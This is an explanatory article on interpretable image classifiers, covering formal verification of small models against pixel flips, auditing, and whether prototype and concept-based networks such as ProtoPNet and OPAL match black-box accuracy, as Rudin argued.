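| 1 | 200 | 171 | 200 | 184 |
| 3 | 162 | 45 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 | 124 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For 184 of the 200 digits, flipping any single pixel is guaranteed not to reverse the larger machine's verdict. The guarantee covers each class's yes-or-no verdict separately, not the final choice among ten classes. It also applies to pixels after binarisation. Because binarisation used local thresholds, changing one grey pixel could flip several bits.

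The one-flip result is less impressive than it looks, because there are only 784 ways to flip one pixel and anyone could try them all, even on a black-box model. Three flips give about 80 million combinations, which a gate network that labels a million digits per second could check in about 80 seconds. A solver becomes necessary only at five flips, where there are 2.4 trillion combinations, and the solver did not prove anything for five flips.

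Such proofs don't require readable rules either. Przybysz and colleagues compared their results with published ones for a binarised neural network, whose weights and internal values have only two levels and no stated meaning. On digits with photographs in the background, the Tsetlin machine was safe from one flip on 72.5% of the images and the neural network on about 72%. Models seem to be easy to verify because they are small and work with bits.

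Solvers are more useful for questions about all possible inputs. Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, asked whether a gate network could give different labels to two people who differ only in gender, ethnicity or age. Testing a sample of people can't rule this out. For one 150-gate network trained on credit data, they proved that changing only the applicant's age never changes the decision. For gender and ethnicity, they searched for the level of confidence above which the label can't change. The solver finished within eight hours for every network except the larger ones trained on the credit data. But the datasets were tables with 7 to 16 features, and the biggest networks had 900 gates.

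### Auditing and debugging

An auditor often wants to know only whether a classifier uses a particular part of the image, such as the corner of an X-ray where the machine prints its serial number. For a decision tree that tests single pixels, the auditor can check the list of pixels it tests. A ten-level tree has at most 1,023 tests, and if none of them involves the corner, the corner can't affect the label. An auditor could establish this in an afternoon without working through any individual decisions. The same check works for a sparse linear model. A BagNet allows a weaker check, one image at a time, because its heatmap shows exactly how much the patches in that corner contributed to the image's score. A readable last layer on an ordinary backbone allows no such check, because any of the features it uses may depend on the corner.

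Debugging needs even less understanding, because the person looking for faults has time, can choose the inputs, and only has to understand one suspicious part of the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the weights to work out where their model would make errors and design their misleading apartments. They say this would have been harder with a black box, although seeing the same weights made their participants worse at catching errors. In image models, BagNet heatmaps showed that fingers count as evidence for a tench, and Pearce and colleagues used eigenvectors to find border pixels that could fool their network.

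To predict a model's output, people need a small number of steps to follow and features they recognise, but they don't need to understand the layers that compute those features. People could predict the choices of Wong and colleagues' sparse last layer far better than chance, although nobody can read the ResNet-50 underneath it. A person can inspect any of the 61 million gates in Petersen and colleagues' largest network, but would need almost two years to follow one decision. That network has about 68,000 times as many gates as the largest networks that Kresse and colleagues verified. For now, its openness is more useful to chip designers than to people who want an explanation.

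## Whether image recognition is an exception to the claim that interpretability costs no accuracy

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argued that a general trade-off between interpretability and accuracy is not inevitable. Image recognition looks like an instance of such a trade-off, because the classifiers that a person can follow are inaccurate on photographs, while some that are hard to follow are accurate.

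### What Rudin claimed

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wrote about decisions such as bail and medical treatment. She called it "a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability". Her main evidence comes from structured data with naturally meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of past offences. She wrote that simple models like logistic regression and short rule lists often do about as well on such data as neural networks and random forests, once the data is properly prepared.

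One of her examples is a classifier with three rules. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial product that uses over 130 factors.

Rudin also argued that interpretability can raise accuracy, because people who understand a model can find mistakes in its data. In her work predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved performance significantly. Image benchmarks mostly rule out this kind of gain, because everyone has to use the same pictures and labels.

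She was more cautious about images, claiming only that some forms of interpretability can be built into vision models without losing accuracy. She accepted that deep learning had brought major gains in computer vision, and wrote that "sparsity in pixel space does not make sense" as a measure of interpretability. The sparse oblique trees for centred digits are arguably an exception.

Her definition of interpretability is also broad. It covers models whose form makes them useful to someone or fits what people know about the subject, with fully transparent models at one end of the range. A network with an unreadable backbone can therefore qualify. She does not claim in the paper that a model transparent from the pixels up could match a ResNet's accuracy.

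### Comparing birds with remembered birds

Rudin's main image example was ProtoPNet, a network she helped develop. *This Looks Like That*, which introduced it, starts from how people explain a difficult identification, by pointing at parts of the picture and saying what they resemble. In an example from *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), the network labels a bird a clay-colored sparrow because its head and wing bars look like those of clay-colored sparrows in the training photographs.

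An ordinary convolutional backbone first turns the image into a grid of feature lists. Each class has several prototypes, which are also feature lists, each linked to part of a training image. The network compares every prototype with every position in the grid and keeps the best match. A common formula for the similarity, which Lin and Wright (2026), in *Diverse by Design*, also use, is

similarity = max over positions of log[(d² + 1)/(d² + ε)]

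where d is the distance between the two feature lists and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With ε = 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of 2.4, and a squared distance of 1 gives 0.7.

The score for each class is a weighted sum of these similarities. If every weight is 1, a photograph that matches the sparrow's head prototype with similarity 2.4 and its wing-bar prototype with similarity 0.7 scores 3.1 for sparrow. If the same photograph matches each of the two finch prototypes with similarity 0.7, it scores 1.4 for finch, so the classifier labels it "sparrow".

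### Accuracy beside ordinary networks

Rudin described prototype networks as approximately as accurate as the networks they came from. *This Looks Like That* (2018) reports that ProtoPNet, a prototype network, was within 3 percentage points of its unmodified baseline on photographs of 196 car models. Three ProtoPNets combined reached 91.4%, about level with some leading black-box models of the time, which scored 91.3% to 92.8%. "No loss" somewhat overstates these results, because there was a gap of up to 3 points from the baseline and it took several combined networks to match the black-box models.

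Later comparisons are less favourable to ProtoPNet. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) compares it with ConvNeXt-Tiny, an ordinary convolutional network, on five datasets of similar-looking classes. The comparison also includes ProtoTree, the decision tree from the *HIVE* experiments, and the paper's own model, OPAL.

| Model | 200 birds | 196 cars | 37 cat and dog breeds | 120 dog breeds | 102 flowers |
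|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.2% | 87.8% | 91.0% | 85.3% | 95.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 86.1% | 80.9% | 77.4% | 92.1% |
| ProtoTree | 82.2% | 86.6% | 75.0% | 58.9% | 17.5% |
| OPAL | 85.6% | 90.3% | 92.8% | 86.9% | 96.1% |

ProtoPNet's accuracy is 1.7 to 10.1 points below ConvNeXt-Tiny's. Some of the older models' results come from earlier papers and may involve other backbones, so these gaps don't measure how much the prototypes alone reduce accuracy. ProtoTree is within about two points of ConvNeXt-Tiny on birds and cars but labels fewer than one in five flowers correctly. The flower result looks more like a training failure than a limit of decision trees, since neural-backed trees match their networks' accuracy on other datasets.

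OPAL has a simpler final stage. Each class has five channels, and at every position in the image the network divides a total of 1 among all the channels of all the classes. It keeps each channel's highest share anywhere in the image. It then in effect picks the class whose five highest shares have the largest sum, although Carretero and colleagues describe this step as finding the nearest of several fixed, perpendicular vectors. The design therefore favours classes with evidence from several parts. If each class had two channels, for example, a class with shares of 0.6 and 0.5 would beat one with 0.9 and 0.1.

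Carretero and colleagues tested nine backbones on the five datasets. OPAL matched or beat the ordinary network in 39 of the 45 cases and never lost more than one point. Its average gain was 2.94 points, and with ResNet-50 on cars it gained 12.4.

Gains that large probably come more from weak baselines than from interpretability. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 71.9% on cars, about 20 points below the black-box models that *This Looks Like That* had listed years earlier. ConvNeXt-Base scored 82.1%, lower than ConvNeXt-Tiny, which is a third of its size. All the networks shared one training recipe, which apparently didn't suit the ordinary ones.

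A better test compares two versions of OPAL. One omits the competition between channels and the maximum over positions, so it keeps the fixed vectors but cannot link each score to one place in the image. It averages 90.1% accuracy over the five datasets, compared with 90.3% for the full model. The fixed vectors therefore account for most of the gain over ConvNeXt-Tiny, and linking the evidence to places does not lower average accuracy.

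OPAL reached 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet, close to the 76.7% of its ConvNeXt-Tiny baseline, but both are about four points below a well-trained DeiT-S.

### Similar according to what?

A prototype network explains a label by showing two similar patches, but an unreadable backbone computes the similarity. The patches may have similar features because both show a striped head, or because both have a blurred green background. A viewer who sees two heads side by side will naturally assume that the heads produced the match, even if the background did.

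Rudin answers that the prototypes and similarities are the model's actual calculations, unlike explanations added to a finished black box. This is true of the model's last stage, and it is an advantage over using a separate model that only approximates the original. But the prototypes and similarities don't explain how the network computed those similarities.

Some measurements suggest the objection matters in practice. Researchers have marked the body parts in the bird photographs, so a program can check whether a prototype keeps matching the same part in different images of its class. Carretero and colleagues list consistency scores, out of 100, of 28.3 for ProtoPNet, 16.4 for ProtoTree and 50.5 for OPAL. ProtoTree's low score fits the earlier experiment, in which people's similarity ratings had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's.

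Lin and Wright found that five of ProtoPNet's ten prototypes for the American goldfinch responded to the background. Their own model gives each prototype a separate part of the network and penalises responses to the background. It raised accuracy on birds from 76.13% to 81.69%, so here the model with more sensible prototypes was also more accurate. However, they give no result for an ordinary network with the same backbone, and accuracy fell when the penalty on background responses was too strict.

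The highlighted patches can also mislead. Carretero and colleagues call the patch at a channel's highest value the "exact evidence" for it, but the features at that position can depend on a much larger area, whereas a BagNet guarantees that they depend only on the patch.

### Why a simple, accurate model might exist

Rudin also gave a general reason to expect accurate interpretable models. The Rashomon set for a dataset contains every model whose accuracy is within some tolerance of the best. She argued that if this set is large and varied, it probably includes an interpretable model. Semenova, Rudin and Parr developed this argument formally in 2022.

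Suppose there are a million possible models, a thousand of which are simple, and the simple ones are as likely as the others to be accurate enough. If 1% of all models are accurate enough, about ten simple ones should be among them. If only one model is accurate enough, the chance that it is simple is 0.1%.

Semenova and colleagues argued in 2023 that noise in the labels makes the Rashomon set larger. For example, suppose two models would score 90% and 80% on a yes-or-no task with correct labels. If 30% of the labels are flipped at random, the better model scores 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 10 = 66%, and the other scores 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62%. The gap shrinks from ten points to four, so if the set includes every model within five points of the best, it now includes the weaker model.

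Arrest records are a noisy target because two people with the same age and history may behave differently. No model can predict the difference from those features, so a complicated model has little chance of being more accurate than a simple one.

### Testing the argument on images

Rudin suggested that when very different algorithms do about equally well on the same data, it is a sign of a large Rashomon set. This is the case on MNIST, where a random forest, a Gaussian SVM and the best single convolutional network are all within three percentage points of each other in accuracy on raw pixels. On CIFAR-10, however, a random forest is more than 40 points below ResNet-110.

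Many models classify photographs accurately, but a large set of similarly accurate models (a Rashomon set) does not necessarily include a simple one. The hundred ResNet-50s trained with different random seeds, for example, were almost equally accurate and equally hard to interpret.

The assumption that simple models are spread at random also fails for pixels. Linear classifiers and ordinary decision trees lack shared local filters, so they cluster among the inaccurate models. The argument therefore gives little reason to expect a simple, accurate model, though one may exist. Rudin warned that such models may be hard to find.

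Label noise does little to narrow the accuracy gap either. When ImageNet's makers rechecked some of its labels, about 0.3% were wrong, and random errors at that rate would shrink a gap of 25 points by less than a tenth of a point. Photographs that show several objects add some noise of a different kind, but even if a tenth of all the labels were random, the gap would still be about 22.5 points. On CIFAR-10, a pretrained transformer correctly predicts 99.5% of the test labels, so very few of them can be random errors.

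Images with noisier labels would be a fairer test. Doctors often disagree about medical images, so if the argument is right, the accuracy gap should be smaller there. MedicalPatchNet did lose less accuracy on chest X-rays than on everyday photographs. That result is only weak support, since many signs of disease are small enough to fit inside one square, which could also explain the smaller loss.

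On CIFAR-10, an ordinary decision tree that used ResNet-18's features instead of raw pixels came within about one percentage point of the network's accuracy. A trained backbone seems to turn photographs into data on which simple and complicated models do equally well, as Rudin's thesis predicts. But her thesis also requires the features to be naturally meaningful, and the backbone's features are not.

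### Giving the features names

Concept-based classifiers first estimate which named concepts an image shows, such as "animal" or "furry", and then use only those concepts to choose a label. An early design, the concept bottleneck model, needs training images that people have labelled for every concept, which is expensive.

Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, start instead from CLIP, a large network trained on images and text. CLIP turns an image into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. They average the embeddings of each class's images, and average those results to represent broader groups such as "mammal". Each concept is then the difference between a group and the group above it, and a class is the sum of the steps that lead to it:

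cat = animal + (mammal − animal) + (cat − mammal)

If embeddings had only three numbers, "animal" might be (2, 0, 0), "mammal" (2, 1, 0) and "cat" (2, 1, 1). The three steps would be (2, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A photograph at (1.9, 1.1, 0.8) contains 0.95 of the first step, 1.1 of the second and 0.8 of the third. To find the steps for a new image, the program works down from the top of the hierarchy and keeps several candidate paths, so an early mistake doesn't necessarily spoil the result. A linear classifier then predicts a label from the amounts of each step.

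Nguyen and colleagues tested this claim on ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and the ten-class ImageNette. They report that their interpretable method had competitive accuracy, and was more accurate than other interpretable methods when there were few training images per class. Their black-box comparison picks the class whose average CLIP embedding is closest to the image's. Any parity therefore applies only to the steps after CLIP, and doesn't show that the method matches the best networks for these datasets.

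The method also cannot guarantee that the names are accurate. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the step from "bear" to "polar bear" might stand for white fur, but it contains everything that differs between the two sets of photographs, which probably includes snow. They measure how often the program finds the correct path through the hierarchy, but the class determines the path, so a black box that recognised a cat could look up "mammal" and "animal" and get a perfect score.

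Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, make the most general claim, that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". They set three conditions for an interpretable model. Its concepts must respond to changes in the image as the user's do, so if enlarging an apple raises a person's rating of its size, it must also raise the model's. The output must depend only on the concepts, so changing the background must not change the label if the concepts stay the same. The rule that combines the concepts must be simple enough for the user to reason about.

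None of these conditions requires that people be able to follow how a model gets from pixels to concepts. A deep network could compute "size" in any way, as long as its answers changed in the right direction. Barbiero and colleagues also demonstrate equal performance on language models, but this is not direct evidence about image classification.

| Approach | Transparent part | Opaque part | Where it is close to a black box |
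|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Weighted sum of similarities | Features and what counts as similar | Cars, within 3 points |
| ProtoTree | Path of patch comparisons | Features and what counts as similar | Birds and cars, within about 2 points |
| OPAL | Sum of five values per class | Features | Five specialised datasets; ImageNet, within 0.6 points |
| Concept paths, Nguyen and colleagues | Steps through named groups, linear classifier | CLIP embeddings | ImageNet, ImageNette and CIFAR-100, against a simple classifier on CLIP |
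| Standard Interpretable Model | Use of the concepts | Possibly how the model computes them | Language models only |

### Three positions and what would refute them

Rudin holds that images are no exception, as do Carretero and colleagues, because researchers can build interpretability into a network without making it less accurate. OPAL is good evidence for this if a readable last stage is enough to make a network interpretable. The claim would be false if well-tuned ordinary networks were consistently more accurate than prototype networks with the same backbone and the same amount of tuning. It is already false for some stricter kinds of interpretability, since MedicalPatchNet's guarantee about where its evidence lies came with a clear loss of accuracy on everyday photographs. The bare claim that an accurate interpretable model exists is almost impossible to refute, since one can always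 say that nobody has found it yet.

Others see a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy nearly everywhere. Rudin complained that every recent review she knew of implied one. The image results better fit a narrower claim, that photographs are an exception because transparent models match opaque ones on them only when they keep a learned backbone or a copy of one. A model that is transparent at every step would refute this if it learned from pixels alone, without a neural network as its teacher, and reached about 94% on CIFAR-10. The best single Tsetlin machine with plain colour thresholds is still 18 points below that. Even a lasting gap wouldn't prove that transparency causes it, because plain neural networks without local filters also do badly on photographs.

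The question may also be badly posed. *No silver bullet* points out that nobody has a rigorous definition of an interpretable model and considers a widely accepted one unlikely. Lipton had raised similar doubts in 2016, and Rudin herself wrote that computer vision has no clear definition of interpretability. If pixels are the wrong units for an explanation, comparing a tree over pixels with a prototype network may be comparing two different goals. This objection would lose its force if researchers agreed on a measure in advance and it reliably predicted how well people could anticipate a model's mistakes. The measures for prototype networks don't yet agree. In the comparison by Carretero and colleagues, LucidPPN has the most consistent prototypes on birds, but PIP-Net has the prototypes that change least when noise is added to the image.
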